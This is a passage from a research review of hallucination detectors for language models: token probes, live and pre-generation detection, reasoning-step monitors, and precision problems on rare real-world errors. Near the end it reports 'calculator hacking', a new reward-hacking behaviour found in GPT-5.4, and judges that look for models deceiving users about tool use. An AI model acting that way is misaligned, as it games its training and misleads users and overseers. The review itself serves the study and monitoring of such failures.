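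None of these studies compares SpikeScore with a probe trained on varied errors, and the two could be combined. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* trained each probe on a single dataset, so a probe trained on several might produce more reliable spikes. For a monitor that checks every answer, varied training is more practical to start with, because a linear probe adds almost no computation per answer. SpikeScore's follow-up turns make more sense for a small number of important answers that can be delayed.

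## Tests carried out while the text is being generated

A linear probe is fast enough to score every token as the model writes it. Software could then stop the model, or look up a doubtful date, before the user reads a false statement. But a detector used this way has to score unfinished text.

### What changes when the text is unfinished

Later words can settle whether a claim is false, as in the earlier example of a sentence that gives 1947 and then corrects it. Annotators usually read the whole response before labeling it, so the label on "1947" may depend on words that a live detector hasn't received yet, which makes some of its apparent mistakes unavoidable.

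The labels also need to show where in the response the detector should have raised an alarm, so researchers label single tokens, entities (names, dates and similar items) or reasoning steps rather than the whole response. This works well for wrong dates but not for every instruction error. For example, no token is wrong if a user asks for a bridge's length and height and the model leaves out the height.

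Detectors can also be judged by their lag, the number of tokens or steps between the start of an error and the first alarm. Lag means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that always sounds the alarm has a lag of zero.

False alarms accumulate because the detector makes many decisions about each answer. Suppose an answer contains 40 correct entities and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

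1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct entities, about a third of error-free answers with 40 entities would trigger a false alarm, assuming false alarms occur independently. To keep that share to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.13% of correct entities. The share is smaller if the false alarms cluster in a few answers.

Many detectors that score individual tokens read the whole text before scoring any of it, so they can't run during generation. If deleting everything after token 50 would change that token's score, the detector is post-hoc.

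### Predicting risk before the first token

The earliest time to test for errors is before the model has written anything. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, train probes that use only the prompt's hidden states to estimate the chance that the answer will be wrong. If the estimate is high, the system could send the question to a search engine or a stronger model.

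A single right-or-wrong label is a crude training target here, because the same prompt can produce both kinds of answer. The model's most likely answer might be "1937" even though 6 out of 10 sampled answers are wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev therefore sample ten answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong, which is 0.6 in this example. The probe also learns which parts of the prompt to read. It gives token j the weight

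αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hₖ)

where q is a vector that the probe learns in training, and then scores the weighted average of the hidden states. The table compares this probe with a version that runs after the answer is complete.

| AUROC, average of five models | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| After the answer | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

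Waiting for the answer helps most on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Miftakhova and Zaytsev explain that uncertainty depends more on the writing itself as answers get longer and the reasoning gets harder. Their results fit the explanation about reasoning better than the one about length, since all three datasets have short answers. The HotpotQA figures also need some caution, because in five of ten comparisons, probes trained on the share of wrong answers and probes trained on yes/no labels have the same AUROC to four digits, which is unlikely for separately trained probes.

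This kind of warning applies to the prompt, so it can't show which statement in a long answer is false. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each dataset, so the experiment doesn't test the probes on unseen error types.

### Labelling invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues built their detector to flag hallucinated entities, such as names and dates, as they appear. An entity has a clear first and last token, whereas a claim is often complete only at the end of a sentence. Claim checkers also tend to reword claims, so the reworded version no longer corresponds to particular tokens in the text.

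To collect errors, the researchers used the 2,280 prompts in the existing LongFact set and wrote about ten times as many new ones, on specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Each prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, which encourages the model to invent some. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities in the last two groups count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be wrongly labelled as a hallucination.

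Two checks show how noisy the labels are. In the first, a human annotator agreed with the model on 84% of 50 entities. In the second, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. If those rates held in real answers and one entity in five were false, about 44% of the entities labelled hallucinated would be true.

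### The token probe and its loss

The simplest version is the linear probe from the first section, which gives each token i a score pᵢ from its hidden state. It reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training minimises

(1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(y_s, highest pᵢ in s)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log p if the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − p) if it is "correct". The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities s. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others, because most tokens lie outside entities. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to whole entities.

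The second sum matters because a labelled phrase is often longer than the mistake in it. Suppose "opened in 1947" is labelled "hallucinated" and its three words, treated as one token each, score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Ignoring the weights, the first sum adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, nearly all of it for failing to flag "opened in". The second sum uses only the highest score in the phrase, so it adds 0.11. If the phrase were correct, that score would be a false alarm and the second sum would add 2.30.

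In the evaluation, an entity's score is again the highest score among its tokens. The probe does not use later text, so any alarm comes by the entity's last token.

A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable weights in the layers below the probe. Adapters make the hidden states easier to classify, but they can change what the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalizing changes to the token probabilities. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's 52.8% of the time, so answer quality doesn't seem to have suffered.

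### Results on long answers

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first three columns score entities and the last scores whole solutions.

| AUROC | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (worked solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
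| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes perform much better than semantic entropy on long answers. The researchers had to adapt semantic entropy for this test, and it takes far more computation to run.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the probe with adapters catches 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In an answer with 40 correct entities and 10 hallucinated ones, it would catch about 7 hallucinations and raise about 4 false alarms. If false alarms were independent, an answer with 40 correct entities would have none only 1.5% of the time.

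Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their software stopped the model and returned "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

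Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, losing less than 0.05 in AUROC. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but probes trained only on them stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers.

### From invented entities to wrong mathematical answers

Of all the results in these studies, those in the MATH column come closest to a test on an unseen error type. The probes were trained on factual answers in which invented entities were labelled. They had no labelled examples of reasoning errors, which account for most wrong answers to maths problems. The linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.86, so it must have learned more than how to recognise invented names and dates.

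This result is better than most in the previous section, where Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on general knowledge mostly failed on maths. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers, many of them long, from five models, and used the highest score anywhere in a solution. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

The result doesn't show that the probe detects a reasoning error when it happens. Maths solutions have no labelled entities, so each solution gets one score, the highest among its tokens, and one label, based on whether the answer is wrong. The highest score could fall on a harmless step long before or after the mistake. A high score could also reflect the problem's difficulty, since the hidden states of a prompt already contain some information about whether the model will fail.

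Length is another possible explanation. Suppose every token has a 0.1% chance of a high score, whether or not it is wrong. A 200-token solution would then contain at least one high score 18% of the time and a 600-token solution 45% of the time. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, they would get higher scores even though this detector's scores are unrelated to errors.

General uncertainty probably also explains some of the probes' performance on MATH, since scores that need no training did fairly well there too. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy (0.852) slightly beat the linear probe (0.845), although the probe with adapters reached 0.885.

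Success on a better maths test still wouldn't show that the probe detects unfaithful summaries or ignored instructions, because maths is only one unseen type. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that they don't target reasoning errors or contradictions of supplied text. They also point out that a false statement can link two real entities, leaving no invented entity to flag.

### The first token of an error

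A detector that runs during generation may have only one good chance to catch an error, at the error's first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used the human annotations in RAGTruth to compare tokens at different positions within an error. They calculated the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across four models, entropy separated the first token of an error from correct tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the error, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

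This makes sense if the model spreads probability across several false details but, after generating one, concentrates it on a single continuation. Suppose it gives five first names for an architect a probability of 0.2 each, for an entropy of 1.61. After generating one, it might give a matching surname a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05. The entropy drops to 0.20, even though the surname is just as false as the first name.

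The median error was six to eight tokens long, so most of its tokens showed almost no sign of it. Averaging the scores across the error's tokens would hide the signal, while taking the highest score would keep it. This may be one reason the loss used by Obeso and colleagues works well.

However, the first-token signal varied a lot between responses. Part of it may also be unrelated to error, because the first word of a correct name is usually harder to predict than the second. Snel and Oh compared correct tokens at different positions in the text, but the fairest comparison would be with the first tokens of correct names and dates. They also pooled all of RAGTruth's error categories, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds for each one.

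### Carrying evidence forward

One way to compensate for weak later signals is to use earlier ones as well. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found that in RAGTruth a word that follows a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a word that follows a correct one. A monitor can't use these figures directly, because it can only estimate whether the previous word was hallucinated.

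Itkin's detector describes each word with 33 numbers. Twenty come from the text, for example whether the word also appears in the source document. Seven come from an entailment checker, and six from a small language model that measures how surprising the word is. A recurrent network combines them, carrying information from one word to the next. All the versions below use the same 33 numbers.

| What the detector combines | AUROC |
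|---|---|
| Each word separately | 0.730 |
| All words in random order | 0.791 |
| The current word and earlier ones | 0.802 |
| The current word and later ones | 0.817 |
| Words in both directions | 0.840 |

Removing the later words lowers the detector's score by about 0.04, which suggests that a live version would be modestly less accurate. The version that reads forward still uses information that isn't available while the text is being generated. One of its inputs is the word's relative position in the response, which depends on the final length. Its entailment scores cover whole sentences, so the score for a sentence's first word depends on its last. A fully live version might score below 0.802, and Itkin leaves that test to future work.

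The detector also worked on text from models missing from its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.808. When Itkin trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on another dataset, PsiloQA, the AUROC was 0.634. Neither experiment tested a new type of error separately.

### Token labels for mathematics and code

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* is about reasoning errors. Its detector, TokenHD, is a separate language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that scores every token of a solution. The researchers trained it on about 49,000 maths solutions in which four other models had marked the mistakes. They gave more weight to the models that agreed best with a trusted set of labels.

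The results below are for the largest version. F1 measures how well the flagged tokens in faulty solutions match the tokens marked by stronger models.

| F1 on faulty solutions | Maths | Code (CodeElo) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solutions by GPT-4o-mini** | | | |
| Trained on maths | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Trained on maths and code | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| **Solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash** | | | |
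| Trained on maths | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Trained on maths and code | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The detector trained only on maths had seen solutions from just one model, GPT-4o-mini. It lost accuracy when either the task or the model writing the solutions changed, and lost the most when both did. Adding code to the training data restored much of the accuracy on code. This helps a developer who knows that the model will write code, but it doesn't help detect types of error that nobody has collected examples of. The detector also did better than its untrained base model in physics, science and finance. All of these tests change the subject, but the errors are still mostly faults in reasoning or calculation.

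The test leaves out some of the hardest cases, those in which the answer is wrong but the labelling models could not find a mistake. It includes only solutions in which these models found a mistake, and solutions with a right answer and no mistake.

TokenHD wrongly flags about 1.3% of tokens in correct maths solutions by GPT-4o-mini, an average of about four in a 300-token solution. The researchers describe it as a post-hoc detector and don't test it on unfinished solutions.

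### A detector that knows the type

*CORTEX* shows what a developer can do when the error type is known. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, look only for statements that the supplied documents don't support. They run the same answer through an open model twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without, and calculate for each token

Δhᵢ = hᵢ (with documents) − hᵢ (without documents)

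If the leaflet gives a closing time of 9 p.m., the leaflet's presence should strongly affect the hidden state at "9 p.m." in the summary. The hidden state at an invented detail should change less, or less coherently. The hidden states at some supported tokens also change little, because the answer has already stated the relevant fact. The detector therefore also calculates how much Δhᵢ differs from the changes at the earlier tokens that token i attends to. A small neural network turns both quantities into a score.

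Furumai and colleagues report that their detector reached token-level AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 with three open models on RAGTruth's question-answering task, while SAPLMA reached 0.88 to 0.89. Both detectors were trained on the same labels, and therefore on the same type of error, so the gap reflects the benefit of designing a detector around that type.

The full method runs after the text has been generated, because its last step smooths each token's score using the tokens on both sides, on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. Without smoothing, the AUROC with one of the models was 0.916 instead of 0.937. The version without smoothing uses only earlier tokens, so it could in principle run while another model generates the text, but the text would have to be processed twice.

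CORTEX cannot detect a misprinted date that the summary copies from the leaflet, or a summary that is too long. An entailment checker that reads only the leaflet has the same limitations.

### Flagging reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they sometimes correct themselves along the way. A detector therefore has to distinguish a bad step from a chain that is still going wrong. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat each sentence as a step and calculate two scores after it:

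- The step score is the estimated probability that the current step introduces something false or unsupported.
- The prefix score is the estimated probability that the reasoning so far has gone wrong and not recovered.

For the step score, a probe reads an average of the hidden states within the step, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. A second probe calculates the prefix score from the same average and the step score. Its training includes a penalty for ignoring an alarm:

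penalty = max(0, step − prefix)² × step²

If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 × 0.81 ≈ 0.29. If the step score is 0.1 and the prefix score is 0.8, there is no penalty, because one good step doesn't necessarily repair the reasoning.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles and questions that require several facts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
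|---|---|---|---|
| Step score, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Prefix score at all steps, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prefix score at the last step, AUROC | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Prefix score at the last step, accuracy | 78% | 76% | 88% |
| Final answers that were wrong | 73% | 67% | 48% |

The method's 78% accuracy on Llama is only about five points better than flagging every chain, which would score about 73%. The method does much better on the DeepSeek model, where right and wrong answers are about equally common.

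Early errors are the most useful to catch, but the step probe usually misses them. On Llama, with a threshold of 0.5, it caught about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain and over 80% of those in the last third. However, its AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last. Most early errors apparently score well above correct steps but still below 0.5, so a lower threshold at the start might catch more of them.

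### Labels that depend on the ending

The labels in this study contain information that no live detector could have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps after learning whether the final answer was right, and if the answer was incorrect, it had to find where the reasoning went wrong. Lu and colleagues also discarded any chain whose last prefix label didn't match the correctness of the answer. This makes the labels consistent, but a mistake in the answer key can then cause errors in the labels for earlier steps.

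One of the study's two worked examples seems to contain such a mistake. A puzzle about five golfers asks who finished second-to-last. The model chooses Mya, as one of the clues states, but the printed answer key gives Dan, so the study treats a correct answer as wrong. Many of the bad labels are still justified because the model's reasoning repeatedly contradicts itself, but by the study's own rule, the last prefix label should be "correct".

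The same example contains a useful early alarm. At step 12, the model generates the incorrect claim that two compatible clues are inconsistent, and the prefix score rises from 0.24 to 0.52. The labels don't mark an error until step 24, so the alarm counts as false when scored against them, even though a reader can see that the claim at step 12 is wrong.

In the other example, the model has to say when René Descartes lived but drifts into a confused discussion of where he was born. The prefix score is 0.46 at the first bad step and 0.77 at the next, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would detect the error one step late. Seven steps after the first bad one, the model returns to the question and then answers correctly. The prefix score falls only to 0.71 by the end of the chain, so the monitor would still flag the correct answer.

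### Which studies held out an error type

Only one of these seven studies tested its detector on an error type missing from its training data.

| Study | Could it decide before the text is complete? | Errors in training | Type held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miftakhova and Zaytsev | Yes, before the first token | Wrong short answers | No |
| Obeso and colleagues | Yes, at each token | Invented entities | Yes, wrong maths answers |
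| Snel and Oh | Yes, at each token | None, because entropy needs no training | No separate results by type |
| Itkin | Only with changes to its inputs | Faithfulness errors | No |
| *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* | Not tested | Reasoning errors | No |
| Furumai and colleagues | Only without smoothing | Faithfulness errors | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes, after each step | Factual and reasoning errors together | No |

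Even the maths test by Obeso and colleagues doesn't fully combine the two difficulties, because it gives each solution a single score, which doesn't show when the alarm would have sounded. Token labels like those used for TokenHD would allow a stricter test. Researchers could set the entity probe's threshold using factual answers, run the probe on maths solutions with that threshold, and measure how soon after the first marked mistake it raises an alarm and how many correct solutions it interrupts.

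## Tests on errors that arose in real use

Researchers can leave an error type out of the training data only if somebody has already thought of that type. People ask chatbots whatever they like, so ordinary use may produce some errors of types nobody has thought of. Errors from ordinary use are therefore the closest available test of whether a detector could handle a type it wasn't trained on, although many of them will still resemble errors in its training data.

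Researchers give up a lot of control when they test on errors that arose in real use. Hallucinations may be so rare that reading a thousand texts yields only twenty. Since nobody inserted the errors, there is no record of where they are, and the people who look for them often disagree. Researchers also can't control the mix of error types. The detectors below work on finished text, so none of these tests involves a decision made before the text is complete.

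### Real conversations from 2023

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* introduces AuthenHallu, a set of 400 conversations between people and chatbots. They come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations from April to August 2023. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote the answers in 46% of the 400 conversations, and GPT-4 wrote them in about 1%.

The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They removed unsafe conversations and topics that consisted mainly of stories or code, then grouped the rest by topic and took those closest to the centre of each group. This method selects typical conversations, so it was unlikely to include unusual requests, which may well cause the least familiar errors.

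Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. The three annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination had a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scoring one annotator's labels against another's gave an average F1 of 0.74.

Of the 800 answers, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. The annotators classified 157 of these as conflicts with facts, 85 as conflicts with the user's input and 9 as conflicts with the model's own context. The second group includes ignored requests. In one example, a user asks how to make an illegal drug and the model describes the drug instead, which many people would call a sensible evasion. The third group includes algebra that contradicts itself, which is a reasoning error.

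Some errors fit more than one of these groups. One answer gives the same formula for the energy of a falling object and a lifted one, then concludes that the energies differ. The annotators called this a conflict with facts, but it is just as clearly a reasoning error. The paper reports how well the annotators agreed on whether an error existed, but not how well they agreed on its type.

Error rates ranged from 60% for maths and for dates to zero in six of the 24 topics. These rates are rough, because each topic had only 17 conversations on average, and they are also out of date. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current traffic. Its researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, another public collection, and had five newer models rewrite the last answer in each. The same method could update AuthenHallu, but people would have to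 label the new answers.

### Noticing an error and naming it

The researchers used six open models as judges in two tests. In the first, which tested type-agnostic detection, the judge saw a question and an answer and decided whether the answer conflicted with the input, the context or known facts. In the second, the researchers told the judge that the answer contained a hallucination and asked which of the three types it was.

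The last column gives the average F1 for the three types, weighted by how common each type is. The bottom row shows the result of always answering "hallucination" in the first test and always answering "conflict with facts" in the second.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 for noticing | F1 for naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63% | 65% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54% | 72% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
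| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 49% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 46% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Same answer every time | 31% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Qwen-3-32B was the best at detecting errors. It found 162 of the 251 hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 94 of the 549 correct answers, a false positive rate of 17%. Its F1 score of 0.64 is far from reliable, but the annotators reached only 0.74 when scored against one another.

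The same model was second worst at naming errors, and would have done better by calling every one a conflict with facts. Gemma-3-27B did well on both tests but did not correctly identify any of the nine conflicts with context. Noticing errors and naming them therefore seem largely separate skills, as they were for the judge on Trajel, which flagged most logical errors without recognising them as logical. The tests on AuthenHallu can't show how often a judge noticed an error but misnamed it, because the naming test included errors the judge had missed in the first test. Some of the apparent naming mistakes may also be the annotators' own.

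*HalluPeer* found a similar contrast using inserted errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.71 at deciding whether a sentence in a peer review contained an error, but when given a faulty sentence, it identified which of nine types the error was only 31% of the time. A smaller model trained on those nine types was right 84% of the time, but such training can't teach a model to name a type that nobody has listed.

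Combining judges didn't help on AuthenHallu. The best majority vote had an F1 of 0.63, slightly below Qwen-3-32B alone, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing Qwen-3-32B the first exchange when it assessed the second answer raised its precision to 68% but lowered its recall to 61%. The same change lowered the F1 of the other five models.

### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

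Almost a third of the answers in AuthenHallu contain a hallucination. Where errors are much rarer, even if a detector finds all of them, most of the answers it flags may still be correct.

*HalluPeer* trained detectors on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model had inserted errors into these reviews, following a list of 205 specific kinds grouped under nine broad types. *HalluPeer* then tested the detectors on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another conference, NeurIPS. Two experts had compared the NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 of them (1.7%).

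People, not a language model, wrote these reviews and made the errors in them. The errors still resemble faithfulness errors, because each review misstates the paper or goes beyond it. In other NeurIPS reviews, for example, one reviewer named the model Phi-3 when the paper used Phi-2, and another wrote that a method minimises a quantity that it maximises.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
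|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors with a false positive rate of 22.1%. That rate sounds tolerable, but 22.1% of 1,141 is 252 false alarms, so only 20 of its 272 flags were right. The general formula is

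precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of texts that contain an error, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. With π = 0.017, r = 1 and f = 0.221, precision is about 7%. If 31.4% of the reviews had contained errors, as in AuthenHallu, the same detector would have had a precision of 67%. For half its flags to be right at the real rate, it could wrongly flag no more than 20 of the 1,141 sound reviews, or 1.8%.

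The rarity of real errors explains most of the gap between the detector's precision on inserted errors and on real ones. On NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained an inserted error, Qwen3-32B trained on ICLR reviews had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%, which imply a false positive rate of about 13%. If only 1.7% of reviews contained errors, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 10%. The rise in the false positive rate from 13% to 22% accounts for the rest of the gap. One possible reason for the rise is that the inserted-error set used only reviews whose main points agreed with the final summary of the paper's assessment, so its clean reviews may have been easier to recognise as clean.

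Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer.

Higher precision is possible, since 17 of Claude Opus 4.7's 20 flags were correct. The trained detector found three more errors than Claude but raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra error. That could be worthwhile if missing an error would have very serious consequences and somebody has time to check 272 reviews. The researchers suggest using the detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. If Claude made that decision as it did in this test, the combination would still miss the three errors that Claude missed, so the filter would save money without improving recall.

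Twenty errors are too few for firm conclusions about recall. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 100% for a detector that found all 20 and 62% to 97% for one that found 17, so the difference could easily be chance. *HalluPeer* describes training as "substantially improving recall" for Qwen3-32B, but the improvement is one extra review. The drop from 337 to 252 false alarms is much stronger evidence that training helped.

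The precision of about 7% is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 5% to 11%, but a second check supports it. The researchers ran a trained detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags, of which 11 (5.5%) were genuine errors.

The experiment tests whether training on inserted errors carries over to natural ones. It is weaker evidence about unseen error types, because the training list was designed to cover every common kind of review error. The researchers don't break down the 20 errors by type, so it isn't clear whether any fell outside the list.

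### What operators publish

Companies that run chatbots have access to far more real errors than academic researchers do, but few publish both their method for detecting hallucinations in use and figures for its accuracy.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks one production system of AI agents for failures that go unnoticed because their output is plausible. The researchers fixed their measures in advance and ran the monitor once a day. It raised no alarms in 12 days, so its precision was undefined, and they rightly reported no figure. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier incidents. With daily checks, any failure the monitor can detect would be found within 24 hours, but this is not evidence that it can detect any.

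*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses a much larger dataset of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer. A judge then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the model's release, the researchers run the same judge on real traffic and compare the rates.

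Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 answers, but the judge found 35.2. They describe this behaviour as a new form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

Before the judge counts anything, this method runs an automated audit to find unknown types of misbehaviour that aren't on the list. According to Williams and colleagues, the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but it is a single case that they already knew about, and the audit looks for misaligned behaviour rather than hallucinations in general.

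The forecasts also don't measure the judge's accuracy. Both the predicted and the actual rates come from the same judge, so they can match even if it misses most cases. Precision is a problem here too, because the errors are rare. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that fabricated facts were very rare in such a simulation and that the judge for them was known to have lower precision. If 35 in 100,000 answers contain an error, a judge that finds them all and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms, and 26% of its flags will be right.

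Switching to a better model while keeping the same detector should also increase the share of alarms that are false. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, reports that 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for the newer GPT-5 Thinking. A detector that found every such answer and wrongly flagged 22.1% of the others would have a precision of 54% on the first model and 19% on the second.

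### Errors that nobody counted

Data from real use contain only the errors that somebody noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates don't represent normal use. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

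User reports also over-represent errors that are obvious to users. A user who knows when a bridge opened can report a wrong date, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may not recognise an invented treatment. A test based on reports will therefore contain few of the errors that users most need a detector to catch.

Testing models on errors collected from real use can also distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers collect only questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one will still answer 90% of them correctly and will look far better, although the two are equally accurate. OpenAI took its test conversations from users of earlier models, so this effect could explain part of any newer model's advantage.

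Careful annotators miss fewer errors, but the ones they miss still distort a detector's measured scores. Suppose a set of texts contains 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and the annotators find only the obvious ones. A detector catches 50 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. Its measured recall is 50 out of 60, or 83%, but its true recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The 10 subtle errors it caught also count as false alarms, so its measured precision is too low.

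If the experts overlooked a few errors, the results of *HalluPeer* could change. If five of the trained detector's 252 false alarms were real errors, its precision would rise from 7% to 9%. If Claude had not flagged those five, Claude's recall would fall from 85% to 68%. Any error that both the experts and the detectors missed would not appear in the figures.

Selection had a stronger effect on the 200 flags that the researchers inspected separately, because a detector trained on a fixed list of errors chose which reviews they looked at. Errors unlike those on the list were therefore less likely to reach them. The 11 confirmed errors fit the list, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete. Similarly, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports no missed failures during its 12 days, but a miss would have counted only if a person had noticed it.

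An operator can partly correct for this by having people check a random sample of the outputs the monitor did not flag. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 such outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300 missed errors per 100,000 unflagged outputs. That limit covers only errors the reviewers can recognise.
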